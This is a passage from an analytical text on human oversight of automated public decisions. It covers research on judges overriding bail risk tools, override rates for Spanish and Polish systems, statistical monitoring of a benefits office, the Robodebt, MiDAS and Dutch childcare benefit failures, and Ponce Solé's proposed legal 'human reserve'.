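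Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the judge's decisions when she saw the tool's recommendation, even though she agreed with it more often. They counted a decision as wrong if she demanded cash from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then did not. They also found no sign that she had become better at choosing which recommendations to reject. Following the tool in every case would have produced more needless cash bail than the judge did, though they could estimate this only within bounds because the tool never decided a case. They present the analysis as an illustration of their method on interim data.

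The final evaluation, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar conclusion. It found modest shifts towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the assessment was available and 58 per cent when it was not. Yet new criminal activity did not differ significantly, at 28 per cent of all people with the assessment available and 27 per cent without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change either.

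Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores may have separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in this county. Bail may also have made little difference, since the researchers estimate that only about 5 per cent of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not after paying, say, a small cash deposit. If the second explanation is right, the trial provides little evidence about the value of human review, because neither a better tool nor a better judge could have changed the outcomes much through bail.

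Dane County is not unusual. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research on criminal justice and concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The county continued to provide the scores, and the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* says that commissioners do not have to follow them.

### Judges who override well and judges who override badly

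Averages like these can hide large differences between people. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied about 60 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. They could override the recommendation for any reason and did so in 18 per cent of cases. They overrode about 12 per cent of release recommendations and more than half of detain recommendations.

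A judge may override a tool because she disagrees with it about the facts, thinking it has misjudged someone's risk, or because she is willing to release riskier people than its designers were. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared her results with what would have happened if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. If her group missed court or faced new arrests more often than the lowest-scoring group would have, her departures from the algorithm's ranking had made decisions less accurate.

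Some of the algorithm's 80 per cent were people she had detained, so their outcomes on release were unknown. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, lenient judges released the kind of people whom stricter judges detained. The researchers used the outcomes of those released to estimate the missing ones. Without this step, they could have said only that between 0 and 98 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

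Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The 2025 journal version of the paper kept the 90 per cent figure.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. A court therefore could not have used override rates to tell which judges to trust.

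The difference seems to come from private information, meaning facts about the case that the judge has and the algorithm lacks. In this city, the report also described the charges and might mention that a defendant was homeless or mentally ill. The better judges used such facts to improve on the algorithm, while the others mostly added noise. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release.

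These findings differ from those in Dane County, where the tool alone would have done worse than the judge, but the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested how well the algorithm ranked people by risk. The Dane County researchers tested the tool's recommendations as they stood, and it recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. A tool can rank people well but set the threshold for cash bail too low or too high. The two tools also differed, and the one in the mid-Atlantic city had been built and tested on local defendants.

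Bail suits this kind of study unusually well because the law in that city gives judges one measurable aim, to release most people while keeping missed court dates and new arrests low. The study would count a judge who pursued some other aim, even a decent one, as unskilled. Angelova and colleagues point out that the method is harder to apply to sentencing, where judges may lawfully weigh several aims. It would be harder still to apply to the hardship payment in the benefits office, because no later event shows whether the official was right to grant it.

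### Spanish and Polish records

The European figures are cruder. Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk assessment called RisCanvi for more than a decade in decisions on leave, transfers and parole. Staff interview inmates about every six months and enter their answers on a short form of 10 items or a full one of 43, and the program rates the risk as low, medium or high. According to Euronews (2024), an audit put the number of people directly affected at roughly 7,713 as of 2022.

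About 100 of the 750 people who work with RisCanvi each day are "validators", who decide whether the rating fits the information entered. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, estimated that the validators' rating matched the algorithm's in 95 per cent of cases or more. Validators did not rate any group of inmates without seeing the algorithm's result, so nobody can say how much of the agreement is deference. Staff also enter the answers used to calculate the rating, so someone who expects the algorithm to get it wrong could answer a borderline item differently, and that override would not be counted.

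The tool's accuracy does not settle whether validators are wrong to agree with it nearly always. AlgorithmWatch cites an official report from 2014 that gave RisCanvi a sensitivity of 77 per cent (the share of reoffenders whom it had rated medium or high risk) and a specificity of 57 per cent (the share of non-reoffenders whom it had rated low). Because few inmates reoffended, 82 per cent of the predictions of reoffending were wrong, by an outside researcher's calculation. In a group of 1,000 with 110 reoffenders, for example, the tool would flag about 85 of them and 383 other people. But a medium-risk rating can be reasonable for someone who then does not reoffend, and a validator cannot know in advance which of the 468 will.

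Later assessments of RisCanvi conflict. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, an audit based on interviews and public data, concluded that the system did not meet the required standards of reliability and fairness, and that professionals who used it often did not fully understand how it worked. The justice department told the Catalan newspaper Ara that an external audit the department commissioned in 2023 had found "a robust predictive capacity". Neither assessment establishes how careful the validators are.

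Some evidence suggests that agreeing with the tool can be sensible. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024), participants predicted reoffending, saw the output of a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, and could then revise their answers. The revised predictions were more accurate in every group, including one with professionals who used the real tool. However, participants worked from the same list of factors as the algorithm and had never met the inmate, so they had no private information that could have justified an override.

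Spanish police use VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. Officers fill in a standard form and the software assigns a risk level. In 2022 Eticas reported that officers left the level unchanged in about 95 per cent of cases. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so the override record contains no corrected false alarms, however many there were. The restriction may be a sensible precaution where a mistake can lead to a woman's death. Spain introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in 2025.

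Poland had the lowest override rate. From 2014 its job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. A computer assigned the profile from a questionnaire, and a clerk could change it. According to ministry figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, clerks did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. A short questionnaire is unlikely to have put more than 99 per cent of people in the right profile, so there is more reason here than in the Spanish cases to suspect that clerks left wrong profiles unchanged. Without outcomes for comparable people, this can't be confirmed. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal had found that the rules lacked a proper basis in statute.

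### Blame, paperwork and workload

An official's private information can make an override valuable, but the official may still decide not to use that information. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, describes the choice a Spanish official faces. If she departs from the system's recommendation, she has to write a detailed justification for her superiors, and if she releases a prisoner who then reoffends, she alone is blamed. If she follows the system and it is wrong, people treat the error as a fault in the protocol. This is an argument about incentives based on research on defensive bureaucracy, not a measurement.

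Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions in Kentucky using a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, stresses that decisions changed even when the algorithm's predictions did not, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright suggests that judges followed the recommendations because they would be blamed less for a mistake if an official recommendation had supported it.

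Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Public scrutiny seems to have increased these judges' compliance without improving their decisions, although social accountability may reduce automation bias in other settings.

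The evidence on paperwork is weaker. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial services officers could recommend an override to the judge only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. This fits the idea that officials fear blame for a release more than for a needless detention. But Allegheny's workers also needed a supervisor's approval, and they still overrode a third of the mandatory labels. Overrides can be common despite an approval step if supervisors are willing to grant them. None of these studies varied only the paperwork or only the workload, although critics of the Polish system named lack of time as one reason clerks so rarely changed a profile.

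An agency could test these explanations with little extra work. Dane County assigned cases at random using only the last digit of the case number. The benefits office could hide the fraud score on every odd-numbered file for six months and compare the decisions. It could also ask for a written justification for a randomly chosen half of overrides and a single click for the rest. Neither test would show whether the extra overrides were right, so the office would still need its daily sample of files decided without the system's drafts.

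## On the loop: monitoring many decisions and stepping in

If the benefits office stops checking drafts one by one, its 500 daily decisions go out unsigned and one official, the monitor, watches the system as a whole. She rarely opens a file. She mostly sees counts and rates, such as the number of refusals this week, and has to work out from them whether something has gone wrong. This works badly for one-off mistakes but well for repeated faults, such as the outdated income table, because they show up in the totals even when a reviewer could easily miss them in a single file.

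Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a cycle in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and then watch what the intervention changed. They distinguish between staff who correct single outputs in real time, staff who study the system's overall behaviour and redesign it, and compliance staff who enforce legal duties. In a small office one person may hold all three roles, but a monitor who finds a wrong rule usually needs somebody else to change it.

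### From a warning sign to a corrected decision

Complaints are free to collect, but they come late and mostly from people who understood the notice and had the energy to object. Appeals are more informative because someone has decided the case again. Their success rate matters more than their number. If one appeal in ten normally succeeds and the figure rises to four in ten, the office has a problem even if no more people are appealing.

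Other signals come from the system's own records. Drift is a gradual change in the applicants or the data that makes the system less accurate. It may show up as a rising refusal rate or a growing share of files with missing documents. The monitor can also compare outcomes across groups, such as the refusal rates of men and women with similar incomes. A gap is a reason to examine some of the files, but it does not prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in other ways.

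She then needs a threshold for acting. Suppose the office normally refuses 100 applications a day, and a fault causes 10 more wrongful refusals a day. Chance alone moves the daily count by about 9 either way (one standard deviation), so a day with 110 refusals looks ordinary. An alarm set at 118, two standard deviations above normal, would give a false alarm about once every two months and have only a 19 per cent chance of catching the fault on a given day. Weekly counts work better. The normal weekly count is 500, so the same rule sets the alarm at 540. The fault has about a two-in-three chance of triggering it in the first full week, and false alarms fall to about one a year. However, wrong decisions continue for a week before she can check the count.

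Some faults leave every total unchanged. For example, the system might wrongly refuse ten people an allowance and wrongly grant it to ten others. Only a random sample of files will reveal such faults, which is another reason for the office to have an official decide 25 files a day without seeing the system's drafts.

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not why. Rents may have risen, parliament may have amended the law, or the tax office may have sent a file in a new format. A useful test is to run last month's cases through the system again. If the results differ, the software or its data has changed. If they are the same, the monitor should look at the new applicants.

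Stopping the system also causes delays. Deciding the day's applications by hand takes ten or eleven officials, and without them 490 people wait so that 10 can avoid a wrong refusal. It is often better to hold back only refusals while grants continue, or to suspend only the type of case in which the fault occurs. The office should settle in advance who may order this, because a monitor who needs a director's signature first will hesitate.

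Finally, the office has to put right the faulty decisions it has already made. That requires a log of which software version, rules and data produced each decision, so that staff can find every case with the same fault and reopen it without waiting for an appeal. Repaying the allowance may not be enough, because somebody who went two months without rent money may already have lost her flat.

### Sending unusual cases to an official

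Many authorities combine monitoring with routing, in which ordinary cases pass automatically and flagged ones go to an official. In Germany, section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code (*Abgabenordnung*) has since 2017 allowed tax offices to issue fully automated assessments unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can create such a reason by writing in a free-text field of the return that something about their situation needs attention.

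Section 88(5) of the code regulates the filters, or risk-management systems, that choose the other cases. Officials must examine the returns that a filter flags, be able to pick out further cases themselves, and review the filters regularly. The law also requires that a sufficient number of returns be selected at random for full examination. Without that requirement, tax offices would learn only about the returns that the filter flags, and an error in the unflagged majority could go on for years.

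The free-text field would help the woman who fell two weeks short of the residence requirement. A filter that checks for inconsistent figures would not flag her application, but she knows her case is unusual and can say so. The field helps only people who realise they have something to explain. German law lets the authorities keep the details of the filters secret where publication could endanger lawful and uniform taxation. This makes the filters harder to game, but also harder for outsiders to check.

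Routing also changes the official's work. If the filter sends her 100 difficult files a day, she has to be good at handling them, and she no longer sees the simple files from which she might have learned what a normal case looks like.

### How large a sample, and how long a delay

Let q be the share of cases that a fault affects, and r the chance that the monitor recognises such a case when she opens it. A randomly drawn file then exposes the fault with probability qr and fails to do so with probability 1 − qr. If the draws are independent, the chance that a sample of n files reveals the fault at least once is

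1 − (1 − qr)^n

| Share of cases affected (q) | Chance of recognising one (r) | Chance that 100 files reveal the fault | Files needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 87% | 149 |
| 2% | 40% | 55% | 373 |
| 0.1% | 40% | 4% | 7,488 |

Doubling r helps about as much as doubling the sample, so a monitor who knows the law well and has time to read can be more useful than a second monitor. Random sampling is nearly useless for the rare fault in the last row, because the office would have to re-examine three-quarters of a month's applications.

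A targeted sample can help. Suppose the rare fault affects 10 of the month's 10,000 applications, and all 10 come from the 200 applicants with foreign payslips. The fault affects 5 per cent of cases in that group, and a sample of 100 of them has nearly a 90 per cent chance of revealing it. The office has to suspect the right group first, and complaints and appeals can help identify it.

The formula assumes that a monitor's chance of recognising a fault is independent from file to file, but often it isn't. If only 40 per cent of monitors know about a particular exception in the law, the rest will miss a fault involving it in every file they open. The chance that one monitor discovers the fault then cannot rise above 40 per cent, however large the sample. With 100 files and a fault in 2 per cent of them, it is about 35 per cent. Using two monitors with different training addresses this better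 than giving one monitor more files.

The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more wrong decisions accumulate. In the benefits office, a 2 per cent fault produces ten a day. If the office learns of the fault only through appeals, it may have to wait for a one-month deadline to pass and then several more weeks for the first rulings. After 45 working days, it has made 450 wrong decisions. With the daily sample of 25 files and r at 40 per cent, an official has an 87 per cent chance of recognising at least one error within ten working days, after about 100 wrong decisions. Early detection helps only if the office searches for similar cases whenever it finds an error, because the first error will look like an isolated mistake.

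In their Carnegie Council article, Leins and Kaspersen object that automated systems act too fast for people to challenge them. This is a serious objection for weapons, but a decision on a housing allowance can usually wait until the next morning. The office could hold each day's notices overnight until an official has finished checking the sample.

### Why attention fades

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control, is still the classic account of the problems people face when monitoring automated systems. Like Licklider, she objected that designers leave operators with the tasks they cannot automate, including watching for rare failures. She cited vigilance research suggesting that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

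Research on how well people monitor for long periods goes back to the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Gaube and colleagues also conclude that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring.

The half-hour limit applies only loosely to a benefits monitor who reads a weekly report instead of watching a pointer. Complacency is the greater danger. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. Participants noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The problem largely disappeared when monitoring the engines was their only task. This is a reason not to add monitoring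 to an office worker's existing workload.

Operators also lose skill when their work is automated. They take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than they did before automation, but they get less practice. Some of the best recent evidence comes from a 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres. Before the centres introduced an AI detection tool, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. After its introduction, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI was 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop.

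Loss of skill also limits the office's power to stop its system. If nobody has calculated an allowance by hand for five years, the office cannot switch off the software without also stopping the allowance. Officials who regularly decide the sampled files from scratch remain able to do the work without the software. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

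### Robodebt: warnings without a stop

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering social security overpayments that ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared it with the fortnightly income they had reported. For example, a woman might have spent half a year on benefits with no earnings and earned A$26,000 in the other half. If the tax record showed one job for the whole year, averaging gave her A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights, so she appeared not to have reported that amount every fortnight she was on benefits. If she could not explain the discrepancy, the department claimed a debt.

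In the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) recorded that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily (2026).

Before the scheme, staff investigated the 20,000 or so riskiest discrepancies a year, out of roughly 300,000, and could demand records directly from employers. Under the online system, the department expected about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17 and left recipients to find the evidence, which could be several years old. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes a first stage in which staff applied the new approach to 100,000 discrepancies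 by hand. Their involvement did not correct the method, because they were required to apply it.

After the full launch in September 2016, the department told customer service staff to first direct callers back to the website. It excluded recipients with a "vulnerability indicator" on their file from the fully automated process and had them deal with staff. But the indicator existed to show whether jobseekers could meet their obligations, so it could miss people who had become ill after leaving benefits. Glenn was also concerned about the high threshold for manual handling. When staff did reassess cases, the results could change substantially, as when one woman's debt fell from A$4,386.09 to A$507.55.

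The department reported that complaints were less than 1 per cent of the letters it had sent, but Glenn found that it had not recorded as complaints many of the problems it resolved by reassessment. Approaches to the Ombudsman about Centrelink, the department's benefits service, rose from 835 in July 2016 to 1,563 in January 2017. Just before Christmas 2016, the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. At that rate, a month's delay in acting on a warning meant at least 80,000 more notices.

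The Ombudsman's check shows how r can fall close to zero. Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department held when it made each decision. He had tested the calculations against the scheme's business rules, but the legal fault lay in the rules themselves, so a bigger sample would have produced the same reassurance. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on his recommendations in April 2019, seven months before the government stopped relying solely on averaging.

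A better signal was available in late 2014, before the scheme began, when the department responsible for social security policy had internal legal advice that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. Another came later, when tribunals rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in many rulings. Beach wrote that if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, it certainly was by 2017. The department should have paused the scheme and obtained a firm legal answer after the first tribunal ruling against averaging, because the same reasoning applied to every averaged debt.

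The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal rulings, better ways for frontline staff to report problems, and a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. These would improve how warnings are passed on. But the commission noted that the scheme already faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and the government continued it for almost three more years. Monitoring failed mainly because nobody with the authority to stop the scheme chose to do so. The repair is still under way, and the settlement's administrators expect to pay the last individually assessed claims by the end of July 2028.

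### MiDAS: with and without an investigator

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a US$47 million computer system, in October 2013. A state report quoted by FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) said it was designed to work "without human intervention". Until August 2015, the system could find claimants guilty of fraud and impose penalties by itself.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. According to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the computer had resolved 40,195 of them on its own, and reviewers reversed 85 per cent of those. The computer had started the other 22,589 cases and then referred them to an investigator, and reviewers reversed 44 per cent of these. The better-known figure of 93 per cent, reported in Michigan Public's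 *State review* (2016), came from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

The 41-point gap does not measure the investigators' contribution, because nothing suggests that the agency referred cases at random, and the two groups may have differed from the start. Even for the findings that a person had handled, 44 per cent is a very poor result. In a partial count of such cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72 per cent of the reversals to the practice of averaging a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. This practice was close to the Australian error, and it continued to produce wrong findings even when staff were involved.

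The agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received money to which they were not entitled but had not meant to defraud anyone. The computer may therefore have been right about many overpayments but wrong about fraud, which depends on intent and is hard to infer from wage records. It also worked from incomplete information. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a major fault in importing data.

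Monitoring should have caught this within days. If 85 per cent of findings are unsound and an official recognises only 40 per cent of the unsound ones, an official who checks ten random files has a 98 per cent chance of recognising at least one. Waiting for appeals was a poor substitute, because claimants had taken only 4,955 cases through the appeals process, about 7 per cent of the total. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that when lawyers challenged the findings, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for them.

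The agency ended automatic fraud findings after 22 months and said in 2017 that it was refunding more than US$20.8 million. In January 2024 a court approved a further US$20 million for about 3,000 claimants. Carr writes that by then people had lost homes and gone bankrupt, and that some were still failing credit checks.

### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

Dutch officials took many of the harmful steps themselves. From 2013, the tax administration, which also pays childcare benefit, used a self-learning model to pick applications for manual checks. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that officials who received high-scoring files got no explanation of the scores. An official who knows only that a file is suspicious will tend to look for something wrong with it.

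The authorities could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

A regular comparison of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants would have shown whom the model was selecting. The National Ombudsman also gave a clear warning in August 2017, in a report on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. Tracking lost appeals would have given much less warning than in Australia, because the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing approach to repayment until October 2019. Fixing the model would not have been enough, because officials would still have applied the repayment rule to anyone they checked.

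### When the system carries out a chain of actions

An AI agent might handle the woman's whole application. It would read the form, ask her landlord for the lease, query the tax register, calculate the allowance, send the notice and schedule the payment. If it wrote to the wrong landlord and got no answer, it might close her file as incomplete, and in the monthly statistics her case would look the same as that of an applicant who lost interest.

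Small error rates add up along such a chain. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it completes about 90 per cent of files without a mistake. On a day with 500 applications, about 48 files would contain at least one faulty step. Many of those faults would not change the outcome, so a monitor who samples only outcomes would miss them.

She therefore needs a record of the steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a preprint by Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), calls this "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from the source data through each decision and action to its effect, with an entry for every handoff between agents. In the benefits office, even one entry per step would produce 5,000 entries a day. Software can sort them for the monitor, although whether one algorithm may supervise another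 is partly a legal question. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight of several interacting agents may be infeasible, because their interaction can cause problems even when no single agent has visibly failed.

There is little evidence on how governments monitor agents, and much of the discussion is still argument. Santoro points to Los Angeles and New York, where AI-enabled systems adjust traffic signals continuously, and then imagines a city that lets one platform coordinate traffic, energy, policing and budgets. The platform may set its own intermediate goals. In this scenario, investment shifts towards neighbourhoods that already perform well, though no single decision is clearly wrong. Santoro argues that officials who review the results are too late, because the city made the choices that mattered when it set the system's objectives. He wants authorities to decide in advance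 what a system may optimise, when it may act alone, and what decline in performance should trigger a review or a temporary shutdown.

Advance limits make sense, but the imagined city could also have noticed the shift by comparing spending across districts every month. Monthly checks would come too late for actions the city cannot undo, such as a wrongful arrest, but they could work for road repairs, which it can change the next month.

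The benefits office can apply the same distinction. It can let an agent gather documents and draft a calculation freely, since mistakes there are easy to correct, but require a pause before the agent sends a refusal or reclaims money. The office can also cap the number of files the agent may finish before an official has examined that day's sample.

Stopping an agent is harder than stopping a program that issues one decision at a time. When the agent stops, some applicants may have received a request for documents but no decision, and others a notice but no payment. If the monitor simply switches the agent off, their cases stall. Before the office lets an agent run, it needs a list of points where a case can safely stop, and officials who know how to finish it from there.

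## The human reserve: what Ponce Solé proposed

Reviewing drafts, watching refusal rates and stopping an agent safely are ways to supervise a system that the law already allows to decide or help decide. The human reserve concerns the earlier question of whether the system may decide at all. Ponce Solé (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial*, defines it as a human decision to exclude AI from certain fields because using it there would be inadequate under the rule of law. People make that decision through democratic institutions, mostly through legislation.

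In *Some considerations on the relationship between humans and artificial intelligence*, a set of slides from 2023, Ponce Solé adds that the grounds for the exclusion are legal rather than technical. A program may be able to answer the woman's request for a hardship payment, but the exclusion depends on whether an answer produced that way meets the duties the office owes her.

Ponce Solé, who teaches administrative law at the University of Barcelona, says he first heard the phrase *reserva de humanidad* from Silvia Díez, a fellow professor, at a twice-yearly seminar on legal theory and method. He brought it into the Spanish debate on AI in a 2019 article, and in 2023 the Italian jurist Gallone published a book with *riserva di umanità* in its title. In English, the phrase appears as both "human reserve" and "humanity reserve" in the slides, while Ponce Solé writes "reserve of humanity" in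 *The European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, administrative discretion*.

### The civil-service model

Under Article 9.2 of Spain's Basic Statute of Public Employees, only career civil servants may exercise certain public powers. For example, a contractor might help prepare the file for a fine, but a civil servant has to impose the fine. The law reserves these powers for civil servants because their legal status protects their impartiality and helps them resist pressure from politicians and private interest groups. Ponce Solé thinks that the laws that already reserve certain decisions for humans implicitly rest on a similar basis.

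A contractor might judge a particular case better than a civil servant, but the rule would still exclude him because it depends on status, not performance. The human reserve works the same way. If a vendor showed that its system agreed with officials in 98 per cent of hardship cases, that would not show that the office may hand over the power.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to purpose. Secure employment protects officials who might otherwise lose their jobs over unwelcome decisions. Software has no job to lose, and it may be less open than an official to a phone call on behalf of one applicant. Pressure would instead fall on whoever sets its thresholds. The human reserve therefore needs its own justification. Ponce Solé argues mainly that machines lack empathy, cannot reason by plausible conjecture and often cannot justify their outputs. In an interview summarised in LUMSA's *The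 European Union Artificial Intelligence Regulation 2024* (2025), he said that "machines are psychopaths, they have no empathy".

### What the reserve covers

Ponce Solé would rule out fully automating discretionary powers. He defines discretion broadly, to include choices made on political, economic, aesthetic or technical grounds and the application of vague legal terms that require a value judgement. A statute under which the office "shall" pay in cases of special hardship would therefore still fall within the reserve, because somebody has to judge what counts as special hardship.

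On his account, discretion involves an act of will that goes beyond finding out what is true. Whether the woman really lived at her registered address may be hard to establish, but it is a question of fact, not discretion.

Ponce Solé would exclude both hand-written rules and learned models from reserved decisions, though for different reasons. His proposal concerns formal decisions that end an administrative procedure, such as individual rulings, contracts, regulations and plans. A program that sorts applications into queues, or gives the woman's file a fraud score, is therefore outside the reserve as long as an official takes the final decision.

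The exclusion also depends on the present state of the technology. It rests on the precautionary principle, which lets authorities restrict an activity with serious but uncertain risks before anyone has proved harm. Those who want to automate must therefore justify doing so. Ponce Solé does not rule out machines acquiring real empathy one day, but when he finished the article at the end of 2023, he saw no sign of it in the short or medium term.

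Parliament can lift the reserve for a particular power through an express statutory provision. On this view, it would also have to explain why automating that power respects the right to good administration, because Spain's Supreme Court treats good administration as a principle implicit in the Constitution.

An authority may fully automate a rule-bound power, unless it must first hear the person affected. It may also use AI to support any decision an official takes, including a discretionary one.

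### What is already law

Only part of the human reserve that Ponce Solé proposed is settled law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Ponce Solé calls this a human reserve in principle because the article allows exceptions, including under national law. He also points to German and Catalan statutes that allow full automation only for decisions that involve no discretion or rest on objective criteria. Spain's Charter of Digital Rights reserves discretionary decisions for people unless legislation provides otherwise, but it is not binding.

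Ponce Solé derives the general rule from the right to good administration. That right requires an authority to weigh every relevant factor with due care, hear the person and give reasons. He infers that a system deciding alone cannot do this where the law leaves room for judgement. The hearing exception rests on the same right. Other Spanish jurists, including Gamero and Huergo, reject the inference and see no general obstacle to automating discretionary decisions.

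The disagreement matters in practice because Article 41 of Law 40/2015, the national provision on automated decisions, sets no such limit. A woman who challenged an automated hardship decision by a Spanish state agency could not cite a ban in that article. She would have to rely on data protection law or persuade the court to accept Ponce Solé's reading of good administration.

For this reason, Ponce Solé wants the limit written into national law. In *Reseña del libro “El Reglamento de Inteligencia Artificial de la Unión Europea”*, a review of his 2024 book, Orlando (2025) reports that Ponce Solé would have judges begin by asking whether a human reserve applies. If a statute clearly reserved the decision to a human, a court could annul an automated decision without having to work out how the model reached it.

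### "No Automation Without Representation"

Ponce Solé adapts the American revolutionary slogan about taxation to argue that parliament should set the limits of automation. He relies on Article 18.4 of the Spanish Constitution, which requires the law to limit the use of computing to protect people's honour, privacy and full exercise of their rights. He takes "the law" to mean an act of parliament, so a government regulation would not be enough.

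Ponce Solé has since expanded his demands. His working paper *El derecho a una buena administración, la automatización, los sistemas algorítmicos* (2025) sets out a draft statute of ten articles.

| | 2024 article | 2025 working paper |
|---|---|---|
| Powers reserved | All those with a margin of appreciation | Those with a margin of appreciation that involves value judgements |
| Hearings | No full automation, even of rule-bound powers, where a hearing is compulsory | A person must consider and answer what the party says, but the draft article on the reserve omits this |
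| Role of parliament | A framework act, with no separate authorisation for each use | A framework act, plus express permission each time an authority wants to apply a law by code |
| Place in the law | For example, in Article 41 of Law 40/2015 | That article, a new chapter of the procedure act or a separate statute |

The first change is mostly in wording, since the 2024 article already described discretion as involving an evaluation and an act of will. The third is substantial. One well-drafted act could have covered all the office's rule-bound benefits under the 2024 version, but under the 2025 version the office would need permission for each law it wanted a system to apply.

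The draft also treats the translation of a law into code as a regulation, which the authority would have to open to public comment and publish. This makes sense because programmers settle questions that the statute leaves open. If a benefit requires a year's residence, for example, someone has to decide whether a three-week gap in the register restarts the count. But correcting a mistake in the code could then mean amending the regulation, which would be slower, and in the meantime wrong decisions would continue or the system would stand idle.

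Under a further provision, parliament should draft laws with their future automation in mind. This could work against the reserve, since a benefit is easiest to automate when it has no hardship clause. If parliament removed the clause, no discretion would remain, so parliament would not have to justify automating it. Ponce Solé mentioned side effects in his 2023 slides when he referred to Denmark's political agreement on digitally ready legislation.

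The draft reserves the powers for "human public officials", which combines the human reserve with the civil-service rule that inspired it. Neither a program nor a contractor's employee could sign a hardship payment. The draft leaves the penalty for breaching the human reserve blank, although authorities that use AI in ways EU law prohibits would face fines of up to 35 million euros. Ponce Solé says the proposals still need to be refined.

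### Three decisions at the benefits office

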